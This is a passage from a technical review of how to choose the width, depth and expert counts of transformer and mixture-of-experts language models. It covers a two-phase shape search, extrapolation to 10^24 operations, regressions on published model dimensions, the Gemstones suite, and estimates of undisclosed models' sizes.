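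The trade between width and depth is hidden in another quantity, M/N_a, the compute per active parameter. It can't fall below 6, and anything above 6 is the cost of comparing queries with keys. Deeper, narrower models spend more of their compute on this. Some of the shapes trained at 10²⁰ operations, all with about 20 total parameters per active one, make the link visible:

| M / N_a | Layers | Width | Width / depth |
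|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 2,456 | 273 |
| 8 | 15 | 1,808 | 121 |
| 9 | 20 | 1,392 | 70 |
| 11 | 27 | 904 | 33 |
| 14 | 34 | 592 | 17 |
| 17 | 39 | 448 | 11 |

The best value at this budget is about 8.4, which corresponds to a width-to-depth ratio of roughly 80 to 100. This is a little above 30 to 80, the best-supported range for dense models of around a billion parameters.

The expansion ratio N/N_a also has a second meaning here. Because the number of experts is fixed, the ratio depends only on the share of active parameters that sit in the experts:

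N / N_a = 1 + 31.1 × (expert share of active parameters)

An expansion ratio between 18 and 25 therefore means that experts hold between 55% and 77% of the active parameters. This study's best ratio is a balance between experts and the rest of the model rather than an optimal number of experts. This explains why Wan and colleagues found a best value in the middle of their range, while Sarkar and colleagues, who varied the number of experts, found that loss kept falling as models became sparser.

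### The two-phase search

Searching over even four free quantities would take too many training runs, so Wan and colleagues split the search into two phases. In the first, they looked for the best active and total sizes, setting each model's width to the middle of the range the equations allow. At each of six budgets they trained a grid of 36 models, with six values of M/N_a from 7 to 17 and six values of N/N_a from 12 to 30, for a total of 216 models.

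Loss changed by less than 1% for expansion ratios between 18 and 25, so the team gave up on fitting a law for this ratio and set it by hand, at values rising from 19 to 22. The best M/N_a turned out to lie in a part of the grid with few points, and they trained more models there. They fitted each budget's losses with

loss = a/(x − 6) + b·x + c

where x is M/N_a. The first term rises steeply as x approaches 6, where the model would have no layers left, and the second penalizes models that spend too much on attention.

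In the second phase, they fixed M, N_a and N at their best values and varied only the width. They fitted a quadratic curve to the losses to find the best width at each budget, then fitted a power law to the six results.

Splitting the search this way assumes that if one combination of M, N_a and N beats another at the middle width, it also wins when each has its own best width. Wan and colleagues tested this at 10¹⁸ operations with 144 models covering ten combinations. The loss at the middle width and the lowest loss at any width had a correlation of 0.979. The rank correlation they report implies that only 2 of the 45 pairs of combinations were ranked differently by the two losses.

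This is good evidence that the shortcut can separate bad combinations from good ones. Some of the ten were extreme, with widths below 180 and experts thousands wide, which makes them easy to rank. The search also has to choose between combinations with similar losses, where the team acknowledges that the shortcut is less precise. They tested it only at the smallest budget, on models of 3 to 13 layers, but they also found that width matters less at larger budgets, which should make the shortcut safer there.

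### The recipe at 10²⁰ operations

The complete recipe has five steps. For a budget of 10²⁰ operations they work out as follows.

1. Find the compute per token and the training data. M = 0.04368·C^0.5437 gives 3.27 billion operations per token, and D = 22.8929·C^0.4563 gives 30.6 billion tokens. The two formulas multiply to C, as they should.
2. Divide M by the best M/N_a for the budget, about 8.4. This gives 0.388 billion active parameters.
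3. Choose the width from the fitted power law or the band around it. The example here uses 1,512, near the middle of the widths tested at this budget.
4. Choose an expansion ratio between 18 and 25. At 22, the total is 8.5 billion parameters.
5. Solve the three equations for the number of dense layers, the number of MoE layers and the width of each expert.

At this budget the models have 8 query heads and 4 key heads of length 128, so h is 1,024 and each layer uses 50 million operations per token to compare queries with keys. Active parameters account for 2.33 billion of the 3.27 billion operations. The remaining 0.94 billion is enough for 18.7 layers.

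An expansion ratio of 22 puts 67.5% of the active parameters, or 262 million, in the experts. The attention matrices take 87 million. The remaining 39 million are enough for 1.9 dense layers, at 20.6 million parameters per layer for this width. That leaves 16.8 MoE layers, whose experts must be 382 wide.

The closest shape in the paper's appendix has 2 dense layers, 16 MoE layers and experts 400 wide. Putting these whole numbers back into the equations shows how much the rounding costs:

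| Quantity | Target | Shape with 2 + 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per token | 3.27 billion | 3.22 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.388 billion | 0.386 billion |
| Total parameters | 8.54 billion | 8.51 billion |
| M / N_a | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| N / N_a | 22 | 22.1 |

Every value is within 2% of its target. Comparing queries with keys takes 28% of the compute, so the rule C ≈ 6·N_a·D would underestimate this model's budget by more than a quarter.

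### The attention heads set the depth

The formula for L contains h, the combined length of the query heads, which is an input to the recipe. Wan and colleagues use powers of two for head sizes because they are convenient for the hardware. If the model above had 12 query heads instead of 8, h would be about equal to the model's width, as in the standard design, and the same M and N_a would give 12.5 layers instead of 18.7.

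The effect is visible across the six budgets, where the models in the width sweeps have about 10, 8, 13, 11, 18 and 16 layers, in order of increasing compute. Depth falls each time the combined head length doubles and rises when it stays the same. The true optimal depth is unlikely to zigzag like this. The recipe fits a smooth curve for the best M/N_a across budgets with different attention sizes, and the equations then turn every jump in attention size into a jump in depth.

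This has a limited effect on loss, because loss changes little near the best shape. But the method does not provide a law for how many layers a model should have. A developer who follows it should choose the attention heads together with the depth, perhaps by keeping h close to the model's width.

### Extrapolating to 10²⁴ operations

The budget of 10²⁴ operations used for the 91-billion-parameter dense model is more than 3,000 times the largest budget in the experiments, so everything that follows for this budget is an extrapolation.

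For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the compute law gives 489 billion operations per token and 2.0 trillion training tokens. The best M/N_a is harder to extrapolate. In the sizes Wan and colleagues list, it falls from 10.7 at 10¹⁸ operations to 8.1 at 3 × 10²⁰. A plain power law through these values would reach 6 at around 10²³ operations, where the number of layers would be zero, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the amount by which the ratio exceeds 6. That excess shrinks by about 27% with each tenfold increase in compute, which gives a ratio of 6.7 at that budget and 73 billion active parameters. An expansion ratio between 18 and 25 then puts the total between 1.3 and 1.8 trillion parameters.

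The active part is only a fifth smaller than the dense model that the same budget can train at 20 tokens per parameter. But the depth is almost undetermined. The model would have 123 layers with 64 query heads of dimension 128, and 61 layers with 128 such heads.

Small errors in M/N_a also have large effects at this scale, because M − 6·N_a is now a small difference between two large numbers. With 64 heads, changing the ratio from 6.5 to 7 raises the layer count from 93 to 173, although the active parameter count differs by only 7%.

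The last quantity to choose doesn't have to be the width. We can fix any other proportion instead and solve for the width. For example, if the active experts in a layer have a combined width 3 times the model's, the model's width is 6,880 in the 123-layer version and 9,100 in the 61-layer version.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes StepFun's model of the same name, which has a similar budget. The model has 11 billion active parameters and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule 6·N_a·D. It also has 288 routed experts, one shared expert and 8 active experts per token, so the comparison needs no adjustment for expert count.

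| Quantity | Recipe at 10²⁴, extrapolated | Step 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 73 billion | 11 billion |
| Total parameters | 1.3 to 1.8 trillion | 196 billion |
| N / N_a | 18 to 25 | 17.8 |
| Training tokens | 2.0 trillion | 17.2 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 28 | 1,560 |
| Layers | 61 to 123 | 45 |
| Width | 9,100 to 6,880 | 4,096 |
| Width / depth | 148 to 56 | 91 |
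| Active expert width / model width | 3 (assumed) | 2.8 |

Step 3.5 Flash has similar proportions to the recommended model, but it has less than a sixth of the active parameters and was trained on more than eight times the data. By the same extrapolation, the recipe gives a model with 11 billion active parameters at about 3 × 10²² operations, a thirtieth of what StepFun used.

This difference doesn't refute the recipe, since StepFun wanted fast responses rather than the lowest loss for its training compute. It also kept the model below 200 billion parameters so it would run on workstations with 128 gigabytes of memory. The similar proportions aren't strong support for the recipe either, because both teams drew on the same line of earlier MoE designs, and StepFun's expert share of active parameters, about 54%, is close to what any designer might choose with this number of experts.

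### How wide is the near-optimal band?

Wan and colleagues define the near-optimal band as the range of widths that keep loss within 0.1% of its minimum, and they found that this band widens as compute grows. They take this to mean that developers of large models can round the width to a convenient number with almost no increase in loss, while small experiments need more carefully chosen shapes.

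Some of the widening would happen simply because the best width grows. If loss depended only on the percentage difference between the width and its best value, a band from 400 to 600 in a small model would become one from 1,200 to 1,800 in a model whose best width was three times as large. But the band for M/N_a also widens, even though the best M/N_a falls, so growing widths can't explain the whole effect.

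The 0.1% threshold is also smaller than the noise in individual runs. When the team repeated identical runs, the loss varied by about 0.005, whereas 0.1% of a loss of 2.1 is 0.002. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports larger effects of the random seed in small MoE models, about 0.4% of the loss in its tests of expert size and 0.8% in its tests of width against depth. Fitting a curve to about 40 models averages out much of this noise. But if the runs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.005, the height of the curve near its middle still has an error of about 0.001, half the margin. The edges of each band are therefore rough, and the trend across the six budgets is more reliable than the result at any one budget.

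The learning rate adds further uncertainty. The team used the same learning rate and batch size for all shapes at a given budget, and counted these settings as optimal if they came within 0.2% of the lowest loss, a tolerance twice the width of the band. The first phase at 10²⁰ operations compared widths from 88 to 3,072. Under the standard rule for width, the best learning rate would differ 35-fold between the narrowest and widest models. The problem is much smaller in the second phase, where the widths differed by a factor of 1.8. Tuning these settings separately for each shape could still move the optimum or widen the band.

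The warning holds for small proxy experiments even if the exact bands are wrong. Suppose a team fits a power law to models trained with 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and a poor shape raises the loss of the small model by 1% but doesn't affect the large one. The fitted curve will be too steep, and the loss it predicts at 10²⁴ operations will be about 1.4% too low. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, reducing loss by that much would take about 20% more parameters. Repeating the small runs with another random seed would not reveal the error, because every run would use the same poor shape.

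### Where the method is weakest

The recipe's compute law may have this problem. Wan and colleagues fitted M and D to models with conventional shapes before they knew which shapes were best. Ideally they would have repeated the fit with the improved shapes, searched for the best shapes again and continued until the answers stopped changing, but they lacked the compute. They report that preliminary checks suggested only a small change. Over the range from 3 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations, an error of 0.02 in the exponent of M changes the recommended compute per token by almost a fifth.

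The law also implies that larger models should train on fewer tokens per active parameter: about 150 at 10¹⁸ operations, 69 at 3 × 10²⁰ and 28 at 10²⁴. *Skaling* found that this ratio falls for dense models too. But the recommended model size at 10²⁴ operations depends on the trend continuing far beyond the experiments.

Wan and colleagues also chose 288 experts with 8 active in advance, to match the large models they wanted to predict, and used that setting at every budget. Tian and colleagues found that the activation ratio is one of the two main influences on how much compute an MoE saves, so the most important decision about experts comes before the search.

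Designs have already changed since the study. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion total and 6 billion active parameters. Each layer has 512 routed experts, 10 of them active, and one shared expert. These expert counts could in principle allow N/N_a to reach 47, compared with 32 for the models in the study.

It isn't clear how the recommended range of 18 to 25 should carry over. If the expansion ratio itself matters, the range stays the same, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next falls inside it at 21. If the balance between the experts and the rest of the model matters instead, keeping 55% to 77% of the active parameters in the experts would now require a ratio between 26 and 36. The experts in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next hold only about 43% of its active parameters. Repeating the search with a different number of experts would settle the question,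 and only the values of E and K in the equations would need to change.

The equation for M assumes that every layer compares each token with all earlier ones, so a change in attention requires more work. In Step 3.5 Flash, three out of four layers compare each token with only the previous 512, which cuts the comparisons in those layers to roughly an eighth at a context of 8,192. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use Gated DeltaNet, which replaces comparisons with a running summary of the earlier text. In such models, extra layers add much less compute beyond what their parameters require, so M/N_a no longer determines the depth in the same way, and the best values from the study don't apply.

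Pretraining loss is the study's only measure of quality. This is a particular concern for a method that fixes a very low activation ratio, because there are signs that sparse models do somewhat worse on reading comprehension than their loss suggests. The largest model in the recipe's table has 0.73 billion active and 16 billion total parameters, which is too small for a convincing test of difficult reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 used about 10,000 times the compute of the study's largest runs, and no one has trained a model of that size to check the recipe's prediction.

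Sarkar and colleagues solve a different part of the joint problem. Their method solves for the number of experts, their width and the amount of training data. It searches only over shapes that can be built, so the result needs no rounding. To keep the search manageable, it sets the shape of the backbone with a single number, q. The model has 4q layers, 4q attention heads of dimension 128, and a width of 512q, so the ratio of width to depth is always 128. With q at 12, for example, the model has 48 layers and a width of 6,144.

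One method searches over width and depth with the number of experts fixed, while the other searches over the number of experts with the ratio of width to depth fixed. A full solution would have to vary width, depth and the number of experts together, and show that the best number of experts stays the same when the backbone changes. The test at 10¹⁸ operations supports a similar assumption for width, but no comparable test exists for the number of experts.

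## How far can a regression on existing models be trusted?

No research team has varied width, depth and expert count together at the scale of a leading model. Developers have collectively done so, though unsystematically, and many publish their models' dimensions in a technical report or in the configuration file released with the weights. The regression on the Chinchilla models used one laboratory's designs. A wider sample shows how well the pattern holds for other laboratories' models.

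### Sixteen published shapes

For a mixture of experts, the fifth column gives the width of a single expert, and "+ 1" marks an expert that every token uses.

| Model | Width | Layers | d / L | d_ff or expert width | Experts held | Experts used | Total (billion) | Active (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 12,288 | 96 | 128 | 49,152 | – | – | 175 | 175 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 8,192 | 80 | 102 | 32,768 | – | – | 70 | 70 |
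| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 18,432 | 118 | 156 | 73,728 | – | – | 540 | 540 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 8,192 | 80 | 102 | 28,672 | – | – | 71 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 16,384 | 126 | 130 | 53,248 | – | – | 405 | 405 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, 2025) | 5,120 | 64 | 80 | 25,600 | – | – | 33 | 33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral, 2024) | 6,144 | 56 | 110 | 16,384 | 8 | 2 | 141 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 7,168 | 61 | 118 | 2,048 | 256 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 671 | 37 |
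| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 4,096 | 94 | 44 | 1,536 | 128 | 8 | 235 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 7,168 | 61 | 118 | 2,048 | 384 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 1,000 | 32 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | 5,120 | 92 | 56 | 1,536 | 160 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 355 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 2,880 | 36 | 80 | 2,880 | 128 | 4 | 117 | 5.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) | 7,168 | 61 | 118 | 4,096 | 128 + 1 | 4 + 1 | 675 | 41 |
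| Step 3.5 Flash (StepFun, 2026) | 4,096 | 45 | 91 | 1,280 | 288 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 196 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba, 2026) | 4,096 | 60 | 68 | 1,024 | 512 + 1 | 10 + 1 | 397 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) | 7,168 | 61 | 118 | 3,072 | 384 + 1 | 6 + 1 | 1,600 | 49 |

The Chinchilla regression has predicted well how many layers designers give dense models. It predicts 120 layers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126, and 129 for PaLM, which has 118. All six dense models are within 9% of the prediction, although the largest has more than 30 times as many parameters as any model used to fit the regression.

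Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have changed much more. The number of experts per layer rose from 8 in Mixtral to 512 in Qwen3.5, and the share of routed experts that each token uses fell from 25% to 2%. The expansion ratio rose from 3.6 in Mixtral to 18 in DeepSeek-V3 and 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the ten models is wider than 7,168, so a model with nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 is only a little more than half as wide.

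The combined width of the experts used for a token has hardly changed relative to the model's width. In eight of the ten MoE models, it is between 2.6 and 3.0 times the model's width. The exceptions are Mixtral, at 5.3, and gpt-oss-120b, at 4.

### Does depth follow total or active parameters?

A regression on dense models can't say which parameter count to use for an MoE, because the two counts are equal in its data. Trying both gives very different answers:

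| Model | Actual layers | Regression on total | Regression on active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56 | 90 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 137 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 103 | 55 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 153 | 60 |
| GLM-4.5 | 92 | 116 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 86 | 37 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61 | 138 | 65 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 45 | 99 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60 | 119 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 174 | 68 |

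When given total parameters, the regression predicts too many layers for every model, usually by a factor of about two. With active parameters, its prediction is within about 15% of the actual depth for eight of the ten. This makes sense if designers start from a conventional dense model and replace its feed-forward parts with experts, since the weights that each token uses then resemble a dense model with the same number of parameters.

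The regression's two failures are both large underestimates of depth. It predicts 55 layers for Qwen3-235B, which has 94, and 60 for GLM-4.5, which has 92. Z.ai made GLM-4.5 deep and narrow on purpose, reporting that deeper models reasoned better.

In new power-law fits to the ten MoE models, depth follows parameter count only loosely. Against total parameters, the exponent is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.11, and the fit explains 9% of the variation. Against active parameters, the exponent is 0.24 and the fit explains 36% of the variation, but only 5% without gpt-oss-120b. Width follows active parameters more closely, with an exponent of 0.42, and the fit explains 85% of the variation, or 75% without gpt-oss-120b.

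Active parameters are a reasonable guide to an MoE's width and a rough guide to its depth, but they don't predict the number or width of its experts. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3 have the same width, the same depth and almost the same total parameters, but one has twice as many experts, each half as wide.

### Designers copy one another

Four of the ten MoE models have 61 layers of width 7,168. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's design, and Mistral Large 3 has the same dimensions. Among the dense models, Llama 3 70B has the width and depth of Chinchilla, which took its 80 layers from Gopher. The ten MoE models therefore provide fewer than ten independent observations. Standard errors treat each model as independent, so even the weak results for depth look more certain than they are.

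As with the Chinchilla regression, a close fit shows that designers made similar choices, but it doesn't show that those choices were good. Liu and Gore note that the Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer families all cluster near the ratio of 64 that their own formula favours. They find this unsurprising because designers probably tried different ratios before settling on one. If so, the common shapes are better than guesses. But loss changes so little near the optimum that a small private sweep could easily miss a difference between ratios of 50 and 100. The choices of many companies are therefore good evidence against ratios that nobody uses, such as 5 or 1,000 for a large language model, but poor evidence for any particular value in between.

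### When width and depth rise together

Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper. In the six dense models, the logarithms of width and depth have a correlation of 0.98. In a regression estimating their separate effects on loss, this correlation would make the standard errors about 5.5 times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. The problem extends beyond these six models. When McLeish and colleagues plotted width against depth for the models used in earlier scaling studies and for commercial models, most lay along a single line.

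Farseer, a family of models built for scaling-law research, is the extreme case, because its width is exactly proportional to its depth. Take the formula in which limited width costs A/d and limited depth costs B/L. If d = 64·L for every model, the two penalties add up to

A/(64·L) + B/L = (A/64 + B)/L

Only the sum A/64 + B affects the predicted loss. Liu and Gore's Chinchilla coefficients, A = 381 and B = 2.98, give a sum of 8.93. Other pairs give the same sum and therefore identical predictions for every model in such a family:

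| A | B | A/64 + B | Best ratio, A/(2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 5.96 | 8.93 | 16 |
| 381 | 2.98 | 8.93 | 64 |
| 500 | 1.12 | 8.93 | 224 |

Training a few models with the same parameter count and different ratios would help, but training more Farseer models would not, however large they were. The Farseer models are still useful for other purposes. Liu and Gore used them to test how loss falls with total size and data, and the results agreed with their predicted exponents of one third for both.

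### What counts as a parameter

The embedding and output tables hold a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's, so excluding them from the parameter count widens the range of sizes and changes the fitted exponent.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, measured the effect on a single set of runs. Their models pass on/off signals between units and use a running summary of the text instead of attention, but the counting problem is the same as for transformers. The vocabulary tables held between 15% and 67% of the parameters. When the researchers fitted the best model size as a power of training compute, the exponent depended on the count:

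| Parameters counted | Exponent of size in compute | Best tokens per parameter at the smallest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.75 | 25.1 |
| Layers and output table | 0.62 | 9.2 |
| All | 0.56 | 4.9 |

The first exponent is close to Kaplan and colleagues' and the last is close to Hoffmann and colleagues', so changing one definition shifts the exponent by almost as much as their results differ. All three fits have an R² of about 0.996, so we can't use goodness of fit to choose between them.

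In the same models, counting the vocabulary tables reverses the apparent trend in the ratio of width to depth. The models come in seven shapes, from 10 layers of width 384 to 29 layers of width 1,536. Fitting their depth against all parameters gives an exponent of 0.36 (R² = 0.990), while fitting it against only the parameters in the layers gives 0.28 (R² = 0.994). An exponent above 1/3 should mean that the ratio of width to depth falls as models grow, but the ratio rose from 38 to 53.

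The first fit extrapolates to about 148 layers at 91 billion parameters, where those tables hardly matter, and the second to about 102. The Chinchilla regression includes much larger models, so its distortion should be smaller.

### A close fit and a long extrapolation

A power law for depth fitted to the six dense models in the table has an exponent of 0.23 and an R² of 0.97. A straight line in the logarithm of the parameter count, which adds a fixed number of layers for each tenfold increase in parameters, has an R² of 0.96. The data can't distinguish the two forms, but their predictions diverge as models grow. At 1 trillion parameters, the power law gives 145 layers and the line gives 137. At 10 trillion, the power law gives 247, a third more than the line's 186.

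Adding data can also change a fitted exponent without making the fit look any different. Saunders and colleagues got an exponent of 0.45 from their two smallest compute budgets, 0.54 from three and 0.56 from all four. Random variation between runs was far too small to explain the increase.

Their extrapolation of loss did better. They trained one model with ten times the compute of their largest experiment and measured a loss of 2.76, against a prediction of 2.74. This is encouraging for predicting loss, but it is weak support for the recommended size or shape. Near the optimum, quite different models have almost the same loss, so a formula can predict the loss accurately and still recommend the wrong model.

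### Gemstones: varying the shape on purpose

The direct way to deal with correlated widths and depths is to train models that break the correlation. McLeish and colleagues did this with Gemstones, a suite of 22 models with between 50 million and 2 billion parameters. They used 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 depths from 3 to 80. For most sizes, they trained several shapes with parameter counts within 5% of the target, including at least one wide, one deep and one ordinary model at the larger sizes. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens and released more than 4,000 checkpoints.

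McLeish and colleagues used two methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. The envelope method plots the loss of every checkpoint against its compute and keeps only the points along the lower edge. The formula method fits the loss equation with separate terms for parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. The original envelope method divides compute into narrow bins and takes the best model in each. They had to adapt it because their models varied so much in shape that some bins contained only poor ones.

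The table gives the exponents that they obtained from different parts of their own data.

| Data used | Envelope, all parameters | Envelope, without embeddings | Formula, all parameters | Formula, without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
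| Half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.46 implies a model 24 times larger, while 0.97 implies one about 800 times larger. If the ratio of width to depth stays constant, the number of layers would rise 2.9-fold in the first case and 9.3-fold in the second.

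The value of 0.97 results from the choice of data. Once the early checkpoints are removed, every remaining one has seen between 120 and 350 billion tokens. Compute is roughly 6·N·D, and D can now vary only threefold, so N has to grow almost in proportion to compute, whatever the best balance between N and D might be.

The formula method looks steadier in the table, but not in every test, and a steady result can still be wrong. When McLeish and colleagues left out one model at a time, the envelope method's recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changed less than the formula method's.

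They also chose five Gemstones models and five Chinchilla models of similar size and shape, trained on similar amounts of data, and applied the formula method to each set. The Gemstones exponent fell from 0.70 to 0.63 and the Chinchilla exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61, which narrowed the gap between the two laboratories to 0.02. Much of the disagreement therefore came from which models each team had trained.

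As with the spiking models, predictions of loss were much more stable. A law fitted to models below 1.8 billion parameters predicted the losses of the larger ones with an average error of 0.63%, but predictions of their benchmark accuracy were poor. Even the loss result is a modest test, because the held-out models were barely larger than some of those in the fit.

### What Gemstones recommends about shape

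For equal training compute, deeper models generally did better. At about a billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy rose as the shape changed from 8 layers of width 2,560 to 18 layers of width 1,792, and again at 36 layers of width 1,280 (width-to-depth ratios of about 320, 100 and 36). The same pattern appeared at 500 million and 2 billion parameters. The ranking of shapes by loss was also the same on four collections of web text.

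The advice has a limit for very deep models. To reach the same loss, the narrowest, deepest models needed up to about 50% more compute than the best shapes, and more than 200% more GPU hours. Measured in GPU hours, the wide models did better. McLeish and colleagues attribute this largely to how their software divided the work among GPUs, and recommend timing a few training steps of each shape on one's own hardware and refitting.

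The comparison is less reliable for the widest models. After about 50 billion tokens, some of them began to show sudden jumps in loss. For models with a ratio above 256, the team reset the initialization and learning rate as if the ratio were 100. This allowed the models to reach 350 billion tokens, but most still diverged later. Unstable training may therefore explain some of the wide models' disadvantage. Dey and colleagues' objection to the learning-rate rule concerns the deep models, which did well anyway.

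The moderate shapes don't have either problem. Their results are consistent with the range of 30 to 80 from the CompleteP experiment, but Gemstones has only three shapes at the largest sizes, too few to locate an optimum within that range or show whether it moves.

### Do design features predict performance?

Another approach is to gather more information about each existing model. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 dense language models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each one they recorded size, training tokens, layers, width, feed-forward width, other design choices and the make-up of the training data. Where developers had not fully described the data, the researchers estimated its contents from text the model generated.

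They then trained decision-tree models to predict benchmark scores, first from parameters and tokens alone and then with any other features that reduced the error. They tested the predictions on language models left out of the training set.

| Benchmark | Log-linear fit on size and data | Trees on size and data | Trees with other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
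| HellaSwag (common sense) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, with five examples (exam questions) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. The extra features cut the error by 3% to 28% across all the benchmarks. On GSM8K and MMLU, dropping the straight-line form reduced the error far more than adding features did. This is a reason to be cautious about log-linear regressions in general, since scores on these tests don't rise smoothly with size.

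The result doesn't show that shape matters. Most of the influential extra features described the data, such as the share of computer code. Width also ranked highly in some cases, but Liu and colleagues class it as related to scale because larger models are wider. They did not test whether the ratio of width to depth adds anything once size is known. Other architectural choices had small effects.

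One of those small effects shows how such associations can mislead. After a correction for selective reporting, models with grouped-query attention scored about 3.4 percentage points higher than others of similar size and training length. But grouping is meant to save memory, and there is little reason to expect it to raise scores. A more likely explanation is that it became common in recent models, which also had better data. Shape has changed over the same years, so a regression could also attribute the effect of better data to shape.

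Liu and colleagues describe their findings as associations. They tested two findings about data by training new models with 460 million parameters, and the results mostly agreed, which suggests that a survey of existing models can produce good hypotheses. They didn't test their findings about architecture this way. Their method is also unsuited to forecasting, because decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the sizes they were trained on, and few of the 92 models had more than 50 billion parameters.

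### Guessing the shape of an undisclosed model

Most leading companies publish neither the size nor the shape of their best models, so outsiders estimate the training compute, convert it to a parameter count and apply a shape rule. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of this method because its true dimensions are known. Its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 20 tokens per active parameter, that implies 166 billion active parameters and, by the Chinchilla regression, 94 layers. The real model has 37 billion active parameters and 61 layers. With the correct active count, the regression gives 63 layers, so the main error came from assuming 20 tokens per active parameter.

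For undisclosed models, the compute is uncertain too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. An outsider who infers compute from a model's abilities will overestimate it if the developer's methods have become more efficient. The reported compute also includes training after pretraining, so solving C ≈ 6·N_a·D for N_a would overstate the model's size even if the total were right.

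One estimate shows what a correction does further down the chain. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov revised a guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. The original guess was 3 × 10²⁶ operations and 650 billion active parameters, which follows from 120 tokens per active parameter:

N_a = √(3 × 10²⁶ / (6 × 120)) ≈ 650 billion

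After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov considered a budget one quarter as large. With the same data ratio, this would halve the model to about 320 billion active parameters. But serving a model that small would give Anthropic higher profit margins than those reported, unless it used its chips less efficiently than Nesov had assumed. Nesov therefore also lowered the data ratio to 60 and the assumed chip efficiency, and arrived at 450 billion. Other combinations of the same adjustments would also fit the evidence.

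An error in compute causes a smaller error in the layer count. A fourfold error in compute becomes a twofold error in active parameters and, with an exponent of 0.27, a 21% error in depth. The larger errors come from the later steps. The table below shows a low and a high estimate at each step.

| Step | Low | High | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's revised and original figures |
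| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | 60 | DeepSeek-V3 and Nesov's revised figure |
| Active parameters | 177 billion | 913 billion | √(C / (6 × tokens per parameter)) |
| Expansion ratio | 11 | 33 | MoE models from DeepSeek-V3 onwards |
| Total parameters | 1.9 trillion | 30 trillion | Active parameters × expansion ratio |
| Layers | 84 | 257 | Regression on active parameters, with the errors found in the ten MoE models |

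Each column combines errors that all go in the same direction, so the true values probably lie well between the two. Still, the total parameter count varies 15-fold and the depth threefold, and most of that spread would remain even if the compute were known exactly.

The memory of the serving hardware provides a separate check on the total parameter count. *musings on reported cost of compute oct 2025* (2025) argues that the largest practical model grows with the memory of the group of chips that serves it. The post gives 6 terabytes for a rack of the Amazon chips that Anthropic was using, 14 to 20 for a rack of Nvidia's newer systems and 49 for a group of 256 Google chips due in 2026. At one byte per parameter, a single Amazon rack could hold at most 6 trillion parameters, with no room left for the key-value cache. That would rule out the upper part of the range for a model served on one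 such rack, but the Google system could hold all 30 trillion parameters.

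## How do hardware and serving costs change the choice?

A serving rack's memory limits how many parameters a model can have, but not how they are divided among width, depth and experts. Two models with the same parameter count and nearly the same loss can differ considerably in how quickly they respond and how many chips they can keep in use.

Hardware affects the choice between depth and width mainly because a token has to pass through the layers one after another, so extra depth adds a delay that more chips can't remove. Engineers can cut a wide matrix into blocks, give each block to a different GPU and add up the results, so extra width mostly adds work that more GPUs can share. Extra experts mainly increase memory use and network traffic.

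### A limit on efficient training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used their simplified model, with L blocks of E experts, to estimate the largest training run that a cluster can finish in three months without wasting much of its capacity. The cluster can divide its work by giving each block its own GPUs, giving each expert its own GPUs, cutting the weight matrices into pieces, or splitting the batch of b tokens.

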